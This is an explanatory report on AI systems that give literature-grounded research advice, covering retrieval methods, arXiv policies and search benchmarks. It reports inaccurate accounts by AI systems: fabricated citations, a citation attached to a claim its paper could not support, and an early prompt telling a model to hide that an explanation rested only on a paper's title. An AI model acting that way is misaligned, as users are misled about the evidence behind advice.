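# AI systems that recommend from the research literature: how reliable their cited advice is and where it misleads

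## What are these systems, and what would make their advice reliable?

Some AI systems search collections of research papers and advise users such as a scientist planning an experiment, an engineer choosing a method, or another AI program that writes code. They produce literature-grounded recommendations, which suggest an action, such as using a method, adding a baseline or changing a setting, and cite papers in support. Each system relies on a large language model ("model" for short), an AI system trained on text. The model writes the answers and often also writes the search queries and assesses the papers.

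Older tools such as keyword search, citation rankings and recommender feeds return a list of papers that the reader has to interpret. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, 2026) surveys 34 peer-reviewed studies of what language models add to this work. A model can take a request in ordinary language, pick up related meanings that keywords miss, and explain its choices.

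The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington built OpenScholar, an assistant that writes answers to scientific questions, with citations to passages in papers. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents first and having the model write its answer from them. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenScholar* that the system searches 45 million open-access papers using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts, which a computer compares to find similar meanings) and a reranker (a model that reorders the first results by judged relevance). *Nature* has since accepted the paper, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), and a descendant of the system writes reports in Asta, Ai2's research assistant.

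Omakase, also from the Allen Institute, reads a researcher's existing documents, such as meeting notes or a draft, and works out what stage the project has reached. Without waiting for the researcher to ask anything, it writes its own questions and passes them to a deep research system, an AI agent that runs many searches, reads the results and writes a long cited report. Omakase then condenses the reports into short suggestions. Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues (2026), in *OMAKASE*, give the example of a researcher designing a tool in which several AI agents develop ideas together. Omakase points her to work on finding analogies and suggests that she add a way to transfer ideas between domains and present it as a contribution of the project.

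The third system, Paper Lantern, gives advice mainly to other software. A programmer connects it to a coding agent, which can query it for methods drawn from more than two million computer science papers. Its answers include settings to try and warnings about what may go wrong.

### How a recommendation differs from a summary

Paper Lantern's website shows a sample answer for a user who wants to split technical documents into pieces that a model can search. One of the four papers in the answer proposes grouping material by topic across all the documents. According to the sample, this method scores 0.93 for faithfulness (how closely answers keep to their sources), against 0.78 for a common alternative. So far the answer is summarizing a paper, which anyone can open to check.

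The next line, headed "Why it matters here", states that the user's documents come from many sources, so an answer will often be spread over several of them. The sample ends by advising the user to start with this method and another that discards unhelpful passages, because together they offer "the highest impact for the lowest implementation effort". The figures in the sample come from separate papers, none of which measures the two methods together or tests them on this user's documents. A recommendation goes beyond a summary by predicting that an action will help a particular person, and the cited papers can only partly support that prediction.

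Researchers want systems to recommend actions. Before building Omakase, Siangliulue and colleagues spent eight weeks emailing 28 researchers paper recommendations, each with a short explanation of its relevance. Some who rarely clicked said in interviews that they had read the emails and found them interesting, but did nothing because the papers were not relevant enough to their current problem. One wanted something that would "close the decision loop". The team therefore turned to suggesting actions, such as citing a paper for a claim or revising a hypothesis. The interviews are evidence of what researchers ask for, but not of whether the actions help. A system that recommends an action also decides whether a finding applies to the researcher's problem, a judgment researchers make themselves when they are given only a list of papers.

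### Six conditions for good advice

A recommendation deserves trust if it meets six conditions, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check. A database lookup can show whether a paper exists, but an experiment may be the only sure way to tell whether its result applies in a new setting.

1. The paper exists. A fabricated citation is a reference to a paper that does not exist. When Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, to cite recent literature without a search tool, it fabricated citations in 78 to 90 percent of cases. Advice resting on such a reference has no support at all, however plausible the title.

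2. The paper is relevant to the user's problem. An early version of Omakase gave one researcher suggestions that leaned too heavily on a direction the project had already abandoned. Siangliulue and colleagues traced part of the trouble to a bug that stripped the dates from documents, so that the model took old plans for current ones. Relevance also suffers from authority bias, a change in which paper a system recommends when only the venue, authors or citation counts change.

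3. The paper supports the claim. This is citation support: whether the cited paper says what the sentence citing it claims. In a test that Paper Lantern (2026) published in March, a coding agent was trying to train a small language model better. It asked how to change the batch size, the amount of data a network processes between adjustments. The service recommended a rule for resizing the adjustments, cited a paper of May 2022 for it, and added that the rule was "Validated for Muon optimizer up to 160M params". Muon, a method for making those adjustments, first appeared in 2024, so the validation cannot come from the 2022 paper. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a slip of this kind, in which a model tags one retrieved paper while drawing on another. The agent followed the rule and its results improved. A bad citation does not make the action wrong, but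 it takes away the stated reason for expecting it to work.

4. The paper's own evidence is sound. Some authors now submit papers containing model output that they have not read. CERN Courier (2026) gives the example of a note, left in by the model, telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A system could quote the results of such a paper accurately and still base its advice on an experiment that nobody ran.

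5. The finding is still valid. Superseded evidence is a finding that was valid when published but that someone has since replaced, corrected or withdrawn. In Paper Lantern's *9 Benchmarks* (2026), the coding agent turned down suggested techniques designed for models that could take in only a little text at a time, because its own model could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Retraction can do the same to advice overnight. Tay cites a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after it failed to verify 25 of the 46 references.

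6. The result transfers. Transfer means that a result reported in one setting also holds in the user's. In the March test, two of the methods that Paper Lantern suggested for rescaling the numbers inside a network turned out to be incompatible with the small model that the agent was training. A third suggestion, for limiting extreme adjustments, came from a paper that reported gains on a model about a thousand times larger, and it worked on the first try. Nothing in the citations would have told the agent which of the three to expect.

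Researchers have measured these conditions unevenly. The standard measures of relevance are recall, the share of the relevant papers that a system found, and precision, the share of the found papers that are relevant. But Adamidi and colleagues reviewed 14 studies whose main subject was literature search or recommendation, and four reported no formal quantitative test of the search itself. Researchers have also often tested whether cited papers exist and whether they support the claims they are cited for. They have much less often tested whether people or agents get better results by following the advice, which is the purpose of a recommendation.

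### What arXiv checks

Many of the papers behind such advice, including every one in Paper Lantern's sample answer, come from arXiv, a site that distributes preprints, which are papers made public before, or without, peer review. Physicists started arXiv in 1991 (Lemire, 2026, *Research paper overload*), and mathematicians and computer scientists joined later. It is now an independent nonprofit.

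Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject look at each arXiv submission before it appears. They check whether it is scholarly, original, of interest to the field and in the right category. They can reject plagiarized work, course projects and papers that plainly need heavy revision. They do not review the methods or send the author comments, as peer reviewers would, and nobody reruns the experiments. An arXiv listing is therefore strong evidence that a paper exists, but it does little to show whether the paper's evidence is sound.

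arXiv has tightened its rules as AI-written submissions have multiplied. In late 2025 it began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder reported that arXiv lacks the resources for its own in-depth quality checks, and that the change did not affect ordinary research papers. Those papers propose new methods, so they are the ones a coding agent is most likely to receive as advice. According to Gault (2026), an academic email address used to be enough for new authors to submit, but since January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an established author.

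In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Invented references and placeholder data both count. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity specialists welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. The rule also doesn't catch tidy papers with weak experiments, because it targets authors who leave visible traces of unchecked output.

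Papers also change after they appear. An author can post a corrected version, and arXiv keeps the earlier ones available under their own version numbers. A withdrawal adds a notice to the record, but the earlier versions generally stay readable. arXiv treats an announced paper as part of the permanent record and will consider requests to remove it only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. arXiv can also withdraw a paper that breaks its policies, or flag a concern in the listing's comments field.

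All this preserves a paper's history, which helps careful readers but causes problems for a system that works from stored copies. The collection that Asai and colleagues built for OpenScholar ended in October 2024, so a correction or withdrawal posted the following month could reach the system only through its live searches. A recommendation that names a paper without its version number also leaves the user unsure which version's results it relies on.

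Meanwhile, the number of papers to choose from has grown very fast. arXiv counted 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the monthly total roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. arXiv acknowledges that AI tools speed up parts of research, but complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

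On October 1, 2026, arXiv responded by limiting each person to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that October's total still rose, to a record 42,152. That is about 4 percent more than in September, but one month is too short to judge the policy. Co-authors can also get around the cap by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after the announcement.

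## How does such a system choose papers and turn them into advice?

A system that gives advice from the literature starts with a million papers or more and ends with a model reading a few pages of text. In between, it searches, merges, sorts and discards, and a paper dropped at any stage cannot influence the advice. Most of what researchers know about these stages comes from developers' descriptions of their own systems. Some developers also ran experiments, but these measured the quality of a search or of the answers to test questions, not whether anyone did better by following the advice.

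OpenScholar and Omakase give their advice to people. Two newer systems also act on what they find. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that searches the literature, criticizes a rejected paper and suggests improvements, which a second AI system then carries out. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes BRED, which runs machine-learning experiments in rounds and looks between rounds for papers that suggest what to try next.

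### Turning a problem into searches

People describe their problems at length, but many search engines for papers work better with a few words. Asai and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar, Ai2's public database of papers, handled long questions poorly, so OpenScholar's model first turns the question into keywords for it. OpenScholar sends the original question to its own embedding search and to a web search engine. BRED's model writes six search plans per round, each with an invented research paper title as its query. The AppliedScientist reviewer searches from several angles, including direct competitors, other approaches to the same problem, and work built on similar baselines.

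A short query leaves out most details of the user's case, such as the amount of data or the size of the model, so papers whose results hold only under quite different conditions will match it just as well. The model's reading of the problem can also be too narrow. *NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) describes a system that judges how new a paper is by comparing it with earlier work. Its model picks out the paper's main task and at most two of its claimed contributions, and the system searches only for those, so it never compares a third contribution with earlier work. To catch earlier work that uses a different name, the prompt tells the model to describe each contribution in general technical terms and leave out the paper's own name for its method.

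*Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) presents a system that finds papers matching a loosely described research idea. A model breaks the idea into three to seven technical parts, and the system keeps the original wording alongside them so that a misreading does not replace what the user wrote.

Models can also write search queries incorrectly. When Vats and colleagues let their reviewer query the paper index through a web interface, it invented parameter names and query formats. It stopped doing this after they replaced the interface with a command-line tool that prints its own instructions.

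### Searching by keyword and by meaning

Most keyword search in these systems uses a formula called BM25. As *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) explains, a paper scores higher when the query's words appear in it often, and rare words count for more than common ones. The formula also corrects for length, because longer documents match more often by chance. BM25 is good at finding exact terms, such as the name of a method, but does badly when authors use different words for the same thing. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives the example of "beam-induced background" and "backgrounds from muon decays", which BM25 cannot identify as the same concept.

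Embedding search can make that connection because it compares meanings. But the system computes each text's list of numbers before anyone asks a question, and a detail that matters to one user may barely affect those numbers. Embedding models also tend to struggle with kinds of text they did not see in training, so Asai and colleagues trained OpenScholar's embedding model further on scientific papers. For each question, that model returns the 100 closest passages.

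Neither keyword search nor embedding search is always better. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, scores both from 0 to 1 on how close to the top of the first ten results they place relevant papers. On SciFact, which has 5,183 documents and uses scientific claims as queries, the keyword method BM25 scored 0.652 and an embedding model trained on scientific publications scored 0.479. On LitSearch, which has 64,183 papers, BM25 scored 0.378 and a different embedding model scored 0.485.

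The AppliedScientist reviewer therefore runs both, over the titles and abstracts of more than one million arXiv papers. BRED first uses embeddings alone to select the 120 closest entries from a stored arXiv index. If the index returns fewer than 20 papers, BRED also queries arXiv's live search service. This fallback depends only on the number of papers returned, so 20 irrelevant ones would keep BRED from searching further.

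Vats and colleagues also added a date cutoff. Their reviewer sees only papers that came out at least three months before the paper it is judging was submitted. Without the cutoff, it criticized authors for failing to cite work that did not yet exist. The cutoff is fair for judging an old paper, but it makes the reviewer less useful for improving one, because the reviewer cannot recommend a comparison with anything more recent.

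### Merging the lists

A system that runs two searches has two ranked lists and needs one. It can't simply add up the scores, because BM25 scores and embedding similarities are on different scales. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed a method that ignores the scores and uses only each paper's position:

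**score of a paper = the sum, over all the lists, of 1 / (k + rank)**

The constant k is usually 60. A paper missing from a list gets no score from that list, which *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) expresses by giving it a rank of infinity. Suppose a keyword search returns papers A, B and C, in that order, and an embedding search returns D, B and C.

| Paper | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Score |
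|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | not found | 1/61 | 0.0164 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 | 0.0323 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 | 0.0317 |
| D | not found | 1 | 1/61 | 0.0164 |

Paper B scores almost twice as much as A or D, although each of those came first in one search. C also beats them, because k is large. With k at 60, first place is worth 1/61 and second place 1/62, which is less than 2 percent lower, so appearing in both lists matters far more than the exact position in either. With k at 0, papers A, B and D would tie at 1, and C would come last. At the usual setting of 60, even a paper in 61st place on both lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165, slightly more than a paper that came first in one list and is missing from the other.

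Combining the rankings this way works well when both searches can find the right paper, but it works against a paper that only one of them can find. A paper from another field may describe the user's exact problem in unfamiliar vocabulary, so it comes first in the embedding search but never appears in the keyword list. Dozens of papers that match moderately well in both searches can then rank above it. Using positions also ignores how closely a paper matches, because the first paper in a list receives 1/61 whether it is a near-perfect match or only slightly better than the second.

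Some systems adjust the formula. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) reports that weights of 0.6 for the embedding rank and 0.4 for BM25 worked best for recommending a citation for a passage of text. NoveltyScope adds up scores across both kinds of search and several rewordings of each query. It removes duplicate queries first, but near-identical rewordings can still push the same papers up.

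Cormack and colleagues reported that merging the rankings of several search systems consistently gave better results than any one of them alone. The gains in *MuninAI* are much smaller. On SciFact the merged list scored 0.621, statistically indistinguishable from BM25 alone, and on LitSearch it scored 0.490, against 0.485 for the embedding search alone. In both tests one search was clearly weaker than the other and may have added few good papers that the other had missed. Merging is a reasonable precaution for a developer who doesn't know which search will do better, but these results give little reason to expect a large improvement.

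### Reranking the candidates

By this stage OpenScholar may have collected between a hundred and a thousand passages. Its reranker processes the question together with one passage at a time and estimates how well they match. This is more accurate than converting the question and passage into separate lists of numbers and comparing those, but it is too slow for millions of texts. To train the reranker, Asai and colleagues had a model write questions based on paper abstracts. Meta's Llama 3 70B then rated the relevance of retrieved passages from 1 to 5. Passages rated 4 or 5 became examples of good matches and those rated 1 or 2 became examples of bad ones, so the reranker's estimates are based on another model's relevance ratings.

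In the version of OpenScholar that writes with GPT-4o, reranking made more difference than any other step the team tested. On 100 computer science questions, removing the reranker lowered the correctness score from 57.7 to 52.4 out of 100. The score measures how well the answers covered points that experts had listed in advance, which is quite different from measuring how good the advice is.

OpenScholar then adds citation counts to the relevance scores and keeps at most three passages from any one paper. It also uses citation counts earlier, when its keyword search on Semantic Scholar takes the ten most cited papers for each keyword. Both steps put a paper from last month at a disadvantage because it has had little time to collect citations.

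BRED ranks papers with a model that is instructed to ignore date, venue, citations and author reputation. This gives new and obscure papers a better chance, but it also means that a method can rank as high as the later work that replaced it. Before the model ranks anything, a reranker cuts BRED's 120 search hits to 60, and up to 30 papers go on to the model. If there are 15 or more, the model first sorts them by relevance, using titles and short summaries, and keeps 15. It then ranks the remaining papers by relevance and, after that, by usefulness for new ideas, such as a component that might carry over to another problem.

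Rerankers make mistakes too. To limit the effect of these mistakes, the literature search in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) merges the reranker's order with the order from before reranking, using the same formula a second time. A paper that both searches ranked near the top is then less likely to disappear because of a single reranking error.

### Following references and citing papers

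Following citations can find papers that search queries miss. Idea2Prior starts from up to five promising papers and collects the papers linked to them by citation. A model grades each linked paper's overlap with the user's idea from 0 (none) to 3 (high), with instructions not to give a 0 merely because a keyword is absent. The system keeps up to 15 papers per starting paper and, by default, adds at most 50 in total. The AppliedScientist reviewer has a simpler command that returns papers near one it has already identified.

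The result depends heavily on the starting points. If all five come from one research community, the search cannot reach a second community that works on the same problem without citing the first. Yang and colleagues also caution that a citation does not show that two papers share an idea, and that a relevant paper can fall just below one of their system's limits. The system records why it dropped each candidate, so a user who knows of a missing paper can check whether the search never found it or a later step removed it.

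### What the model gets to read

Even when a paper is selected, the model usually receives only extracts from it. Asai and colleagues split the papers that OpenScholar searches into 250-word blocks, each with the paper's title attached. For a question that draws on several papers, the model receives ten blocks, or about 2,500 words. One block may contain a result showing a large improvement, while the next contains the caveat that the improvement appeared only in very large models. If the search returns only the first block, the answer will probably leave out the caveat.

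Giving the model more text does not necessarily help. Asai and colleagues found that a small Llama model gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but its answers got worse beyond ten, even though it could take in far more text. The version they had trained on scientific questions held up with as many as 20 passages.

Another option is to have a second model read the whole paper. Vats and colleagues found that abstracts were often too short to judge a competing method by, while reading every paper in full used up the amount of text the reviewer could handle. So the reviewer sends a paper to a separate model with questions, such as what results the paper reports on a certain task, and gets back only the answers. The reviewer can therefore miss a limitation that its questions don't cover.

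### When the search never reaches the methods section

An abstract describes what the authors consider their main contribution, but a user may need a detail that the paper mentions only in passing, such as a way of cleaning data or a training setting. If an engineer wants a rule for adjusting a training setting, and the best one is in the methods section of a paper on speech recognition, a search of titles and abstracts will almost certainly miss it.

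NoveltyScope searches only titles and abstracts, and Tian and Liang warn that it can miss similarities that appear only in a methods section. It later uses the full text, but only of papers the search has already found. Yang and colleagues likewise note that the feature that makes a paper relevant to a research idea may be absent from its abstract. A system that searches this way may wrongly suggest that an idea is new, or recommend a well-publicized method over a simpler one that appears as a detail in another paper.

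A relevant paper can still mislead if the system reads only its abstract. Abstracts seldom include the size of the model, the amount of tuning or the cases where the method failed, which help a reader judge whether a result will transfer. BRED downloads papers in ranked order until it has three readable ones for each search plan, so it reads at most 18 per round. It notes each paper's method, results and limitations. Idea2Prior tries to download five papers from a shortlist of up to 60 and does not replace any that it can't get. It can therefore rank a paper first based on the abstract alone, although it labels the kind of evidence behind each choice.

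The emails that Siangliulue and colleagues sent to researchers before building Omakase are a more extreme case. For some recommendations, the model received only a title and abstract and had to explain why the paper would interest the reader. If the abstract was missing, the model's instructions were not to mention this and to "Make sense of whatever you can from the title." Researchers reading the emails could not tell which explanations were based only on a title.

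Searching the full text, as OpenScholar does, avoids much of this. Ai2 later opened its index of full-text extracts to other developers. Coverage is still patchy. The collection holds about 234 million passages from 45 million papers, or roughly 1,300 words per paper. Most research papers are several times longer, so for many of them the collection probably contains little more than an abstract. OpenScholar also has only the abstract when its web search finds a paper behind a paywall.

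### Writing and checking the answer

OpenScholar's model writes a draft in which each citation points to one of the passages it received. It then writes up to three comments on the draft. If a comment says that the answer covers only one type of task, for example, the model writes a new query, searches again and revises. Finally, it adds citations from the retrieved passages to any claims that need support but lack a citation.

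Adding citations in the last step is risky because the model looks for a passage that fits a claim it has already made. The same model also writes, criticizes and checks the draft, so a misunderstanding in the draft may well survive the check. In the test on computer science questions, leaving out the self-criticism lowered the GPT-4o version's score from 57.7 to 55.1 but made almost no difference to a much smaller model's score. Revision can even make a draft worse. When Asai and colleagues were preparing training data, a model that compared first drafts with final versions picked the first draft about 20 percent of the time, because the revisions had over-edited the text or made it repetitive.

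NoveltyScope checks each quoted passage without relying on a model's judgment, by searching for it in the stored copy of the paper. If the passage is missing, the system stops treating it as decisive evidence and keeps the claim only as a qualified remark. This catches invented quotations, but as Tian and Liang point out, someone still has to judge whether a genuine quotation is relevant to the point.

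### From a project document to ranked suggestions

Before searching, Omakase converts the researcher's document to plain text and looks up any papers the document mentions. A model then infers the stage of the project, such as ideation, experimental design, data analysis or paper writing, and writes questions for that stage. A researcher at the ideas stage might get questions about novelty, and one designing an experiment might get questions about baselines and measurements. The model is prompted to keep the questions fairly simple because the deep research system can't yet handle complicated ones.

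Another prompt picks a useful and varied set of questions. Omakase draws suggestions from the resulting reports, and each suggestion names at least one paper and refers to the relevant part of the researcher's document. Omakase then ranks the suggestions by relevance to the project, by how specific and informative they are, and by variety. None of these criteria concerns how strong the cited papers' evidence is.

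Besides having a bug that removed dates, the first version produced too much output. Each document led to between 3 and 11 questions, with 3 to 8 suggestions for each, and none of the ten researchers who tried it finished reading in the time they had. Four of the ten also noticed that some suggestions repeated each other and others told researchers things they already knew or were planning to do. One participant described some of the wording as "word salad".

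Siangliulue and colleagues fixed the bug, switched to a newer model and added the two selection steps. Omakase now also tracks the suggestions a researcher has seen and leaves them out of later batches. The team reports telling the model to drop any thread with no activity for several weeks and to mark down suggestions that repeat the document's own plans. The prompts in the paper's appendix contain milder instructions to favor recent notes where notes conflict and to avoid choosing several similar suggestions.

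The system kept making suggestions based on abandoned ideas. In a test of the final version, one researcher received suggestions about a topic they had explored briefly and dropped, and another noticed several based on plans that no longer appeared in the draft. Project documents seldom record that an idea has been abandoned, so a model has to guess which ideas are still active.

Condensing the reports caused a different problem. One participant said that Omakase sometimes made a "leap" too early, whereas the report behind the suggestion had been more careful and accurate in noting that nothing quite comparable existed. Omakase writes its suggestions from the report, not from the papers, so the researcher reads a condensed version of a summary of extracts, and caveats can be lost at each step.

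After reading the papers, BRED's model drafts one idea per search plan and gives each idea two scores from 0 to 1. The first is for feasibility, meaning how likely the code is to run. The second is for whether the idea builds on a technique from the papers and targets the right measure. The prompt tells the model not to predict how much an idea will improve the results. BRED prefers ideas that score at least 0.4 on both, and tries the most feasible first. If too few ideas reach that threshold, it runs the most feasible ones anyway, including some with little basis in the papers.

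The idea at the top of BRED's list is therefore the one most likely to run, though another may be more likely to help. BRED can rank ideas this way because it tests each idea it selects and keeps a new one only if the measured result improves. Researchers who get suggestions from Omakase or OpenScholar have to test them themselves.

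## Do they find the relevant papers?

In most tests, AI systems that search the literature find well under half of the relevant papers. They do much better when a question describes one particular paper. To test search alone, researchers compare the papers a system lists with a set of right answers, usually papers that human authors cited. None of the researchers followed users to see whether an incomplete search led to worse advice.

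### From a topic to a reading list

People who write survey articles read widely to pick out the important papers in a field, so their choices set a demanding standard for a search system. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 72 highly cited surveys about language models, with 3,815 papers in total, or about 53 per survey. It gave each survey's topic to seven deep research systems and counted how many of the survey's papers each system found.

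OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 20.9 percent, or about 11 papers per survey. Google's Gemini reached 15.2 percent and xAI's Grok 12.8 percent, while the other four systems stayed below 7 percent. Precision was low too, at 29 percent for the best systems. That figure slightly understates their performance, because even an excellent paper counts as a mistake if it was published after the survey. The date cutoff doesn't explain the low recall, however. In 119 of the 504 runs, the systems even found the survey itself, whose references were the correct answers.

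When Zhang and colleagues retested with three newer systems, recall was at most 25.1 percent. These systems improved recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

*ScholarQuest* (2026) reports similar numbers for more specific requests, counting only the first 100 results. A single embedding search found 20.6 percent of the right papers, and a combination of embedding and keyword search found 21.2 percent. Systems that searched in several rounds did better, finding between 26.9 and 31.2 percent, but still missed more than two thirds of the right papers.

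### When keyword search wins

The choice of search tool can matter as much as the choice of model. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,200 model-written questions about a collection of nearly 200,000 papers in computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. Half describe a single paper through scattered details. One of these gives the conference, a range of years, the number of references, the results in a chart and the citations the paper shares with a named paper. The other half are closer to requests for advice, in which a researcher describes a project and asks for background papers. These have between 10 and 18 right answers on average, depending on the field.

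With web search, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 71.7 percent of the single papers, the best result among six systems. It also came first on the open-ended questions, but its recall there was only 26.3 percent.

Hu and colleagues then took DR Tulu, an open deep research system from Ai2, and replaced its web search with a search of their own collection. They compared BM25, the keyword formula, with two embedding models built on large language models. These are the results when each search returned ten papers:

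| Search tool | Single papers identified | Recall on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 81.2% | 30.7% |
| gte-Qwen2 (embeddings) | 63.0% | 33.0% |
| ReasonIR (embeddings) | 49.3% | 26.2% |

When each search returned only five papers, BM25 beat gte-Qwen2 by 29 points and ReasonIR by 37 on the single-paper questions. Hu and colleagues summarize the advantage as about 30 percent.

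Their main explanation is that DR Tulu writes searches that suit BM25. It tends to string together the names of systems, datasets and conferences, whereas embedding models learn from questions in ordinary language. The papers were also long, averaging about 13,000 tokens, so an embedding can easily miss a single detail that BM25 can still match. The embedding searches also brought in fewer new papers. With five results per search, BM25 supplied about three different papers per search and ReasonIR about two.

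The style of the queries cannot fully explain BM25's advantage. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with SearchR1-32B, a system that writes its searches as ordinary sentences, and when the task was to identify a single paper, BM25 still succeeded twice as often as gte-Qwen2 (35.0 against 17.5 percent). The length of the papers and the position of the answer probably matter more. Embeddings beat BM25 on an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, but its documents were half as long, and for 86.5 percent of its questions, the first 512 tokens of a relevant document contained the answer.

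On SAGE's open-ended questions, keyword search loses its advantage and the embedding model gte-Qwen2 does slightly better. These questions are much more like what a researcher would ask an advice system. Developers therefore have good reason to keep keyword search, but not to drop embeddings.

### How shared words bring in the wrong papers

Embedding search compares meanings, but it can still do worse than keyword search when two fields use the same word differently. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which the question called for a paper that used "physics-informed" heuristics, among other details. ReasonIR, an embedding retriever, gave too much weight to that phrase and returned papers on other topics with "physics-informed" in their titles. DR Tulu read those results and emphasized the phrase even more in its next searches, which returned more such papers. BM25, a keyword method, avoided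 this problem with similar queries because the other words in the query still counted.

An engineer could run into the same problem by asking for a "lightweight" or "robust" method, since thousands of papers use those words for quite different properties. The retrieved papers are real and recent, and their titles seem to match the request, so skimming the reference list won't reveal the error. The engineer would have to check what problem each paper solves.

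Irrelevant papers also take up space in the model's input. OpenScholar's model receives ten passages, so if seven are off topic, it has to base its answer on the other three.

### Finding one paper and finding them all

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison between systems fairer by letting most of them search the same collection of papers, with a cutoff date. Otherwise, a system may win because it has access to more papers. Two of the tests concern search, and the results of the two differ greatly.

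LitQA2-FullText-Search has 75 biology questions, and for each one the system must find a particular paper that contains the answer. Asta Paper Finder, Ai2's own search agent, scored 90.7 out of 100. A simple general-purpose agent running on GPT-5 scored 82.7. PaperFindingBench has 267 computer science requests for sets of papers, and a request can specify the papers' content, authors or year. Asta Paper Finder scored 39.7 on this benchmark, and the GPT-5 agent scored 26.4. Bragg and colleagues describe paper finding as far from solved.

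Newer models have made little difference. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (August 2026) reports a score of 37.5 on PaperFindingBench for an agent that uses GPT-5.4, at about five cents per request. The agent searches the full text of papers with queries worded like a methods section. This helps with requests such as "rejection sampling used in finetuning", where the connection seldom appears in a title. A much cheaper agent, which judges candidate papers by their abstracts, scored 22.0 at about half a cent per request.

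Asta users may also get fewer papers than the system can find, because its paper search runs in a fast mode unless they ask for an extensive set (Ai2, *Getting Started Guide*, 2026).

### How one study reached 80 percent

In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), Sahu, Charlin and Pal report a recall above 80 percent, which seems to contradict everything above. They took 250 computer science papers that appeared on arXiv in June 2025 and tried to find the papers each one cites. A model wrote search queries, and the system sent them to arXiv, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. The system then followed the references of the papers it found, up to three steps deep. Finally, a reranker compared the full text of the original paper with the title and abstract of every candidate.

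Searching without following references never got much beyond 15 percent, even with around 100,000 results. Following references took recall past 80 percent, but only in a list of about 10,000 candidates. The picture changes when one looks at lists that a person or a model might actually read:

| Test | The system starts from | Papers counted | Best recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, first test | a topic | all those listed | 20.9% |
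| Hu and colleagues, open-ended, web search | a research question | all those listed, about 29 | 26.3% |
| *ScholarQuest* | a search request | first 100 | 31.2% |
| Sahu and colleagues | a finished paper | first 20 | 9.6% |
| Sahu and colleagues | a finished paper | first 100 | 22.2% |
| Sahu and colleagues | a finished paper | first 1,000 | 51.9% |
| Sahu and colleagues | a finished paper | first 10,000 | above 80% |

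The system that reaches 80 percent recall with 10,000 papers does about as well as the others with 100. The tests have different right answers, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the results don't really contradict each other. Following references brings most of the right papers into the pool, but the ranking doesn't place them near the top. The original papers have about 37 references each in this data, so a list of 10,000 with 80 percent recall contains roughly 30 right papers. BRED, the system that runs its own machine-learning experiments, reads at most 18 papers per round, so the rest of such a list would not affect its ideas.

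The starting point also differs. A finished paper includes details of its methods, datasets and competing work, so it provides a far richer description than a topic or a question. But someone who wants advice at the start of a project hasn't written the paper yet. Omakase takes drafts and meeting notes as input, which fall somewhere in between.

Part of the 80 percent may also be an artifact. One of the ranking prompts tells the model to give a score of 0 to any candidate that duplicates the original paper, so the original can evidently appear among the candidates. If the first searches find it, following its references adds every paper the system is supposed to find to the pool. The published algorithm has no step that prevents this.

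Even so, developers could recover many of the missing papers with better ranking if most of those papers are within three steps of what a search has already found.

### Is a reference list the right answer key?

Recall is only meaningful if the list of right answers is sound. A list taken from a paper's citations is flawed because authors cite papers for many reasons, including courtesy and prestige, and they overlook good work. When a system finds a relevant paper that the authors never came across, the test counts it as an error.

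Sahu and colleagues examined the human citations that serve as the answer key. They had a model, GPT-OSS-120B, rate each cited paper's relevance to the citing paper from 0 to 5. Only 51 percent of the human citations scored 3 or more, which they call moderately relevant. The figures were 86 and 88 percent for lists of the same length from the two best AI rerankers.

This doesn't show that the rerankers choose better references than people do. The judge was given only the title and abstract of each cited paper, the same information the rerankers had used to select papers. A reranker that picks papers with similar abstracts will score well with a judge that rates papers by how similar their abstracts are. Nobody checked the judge's ratings against those of human readers, as Sahu and colleagues acknowledge.

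The low-scoring citations also show how narrowly the judge defined relevance. They include the programming library PyTorch, the image dataset ImageNet and Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. Authors cite these because they used them. The judge gave Adam 1 out of 5 for a paper on fine-tuning, calling it a generic optimization method. But an engineer with a training problem may need exactly that, so the human list can be the better guide for practical advice.

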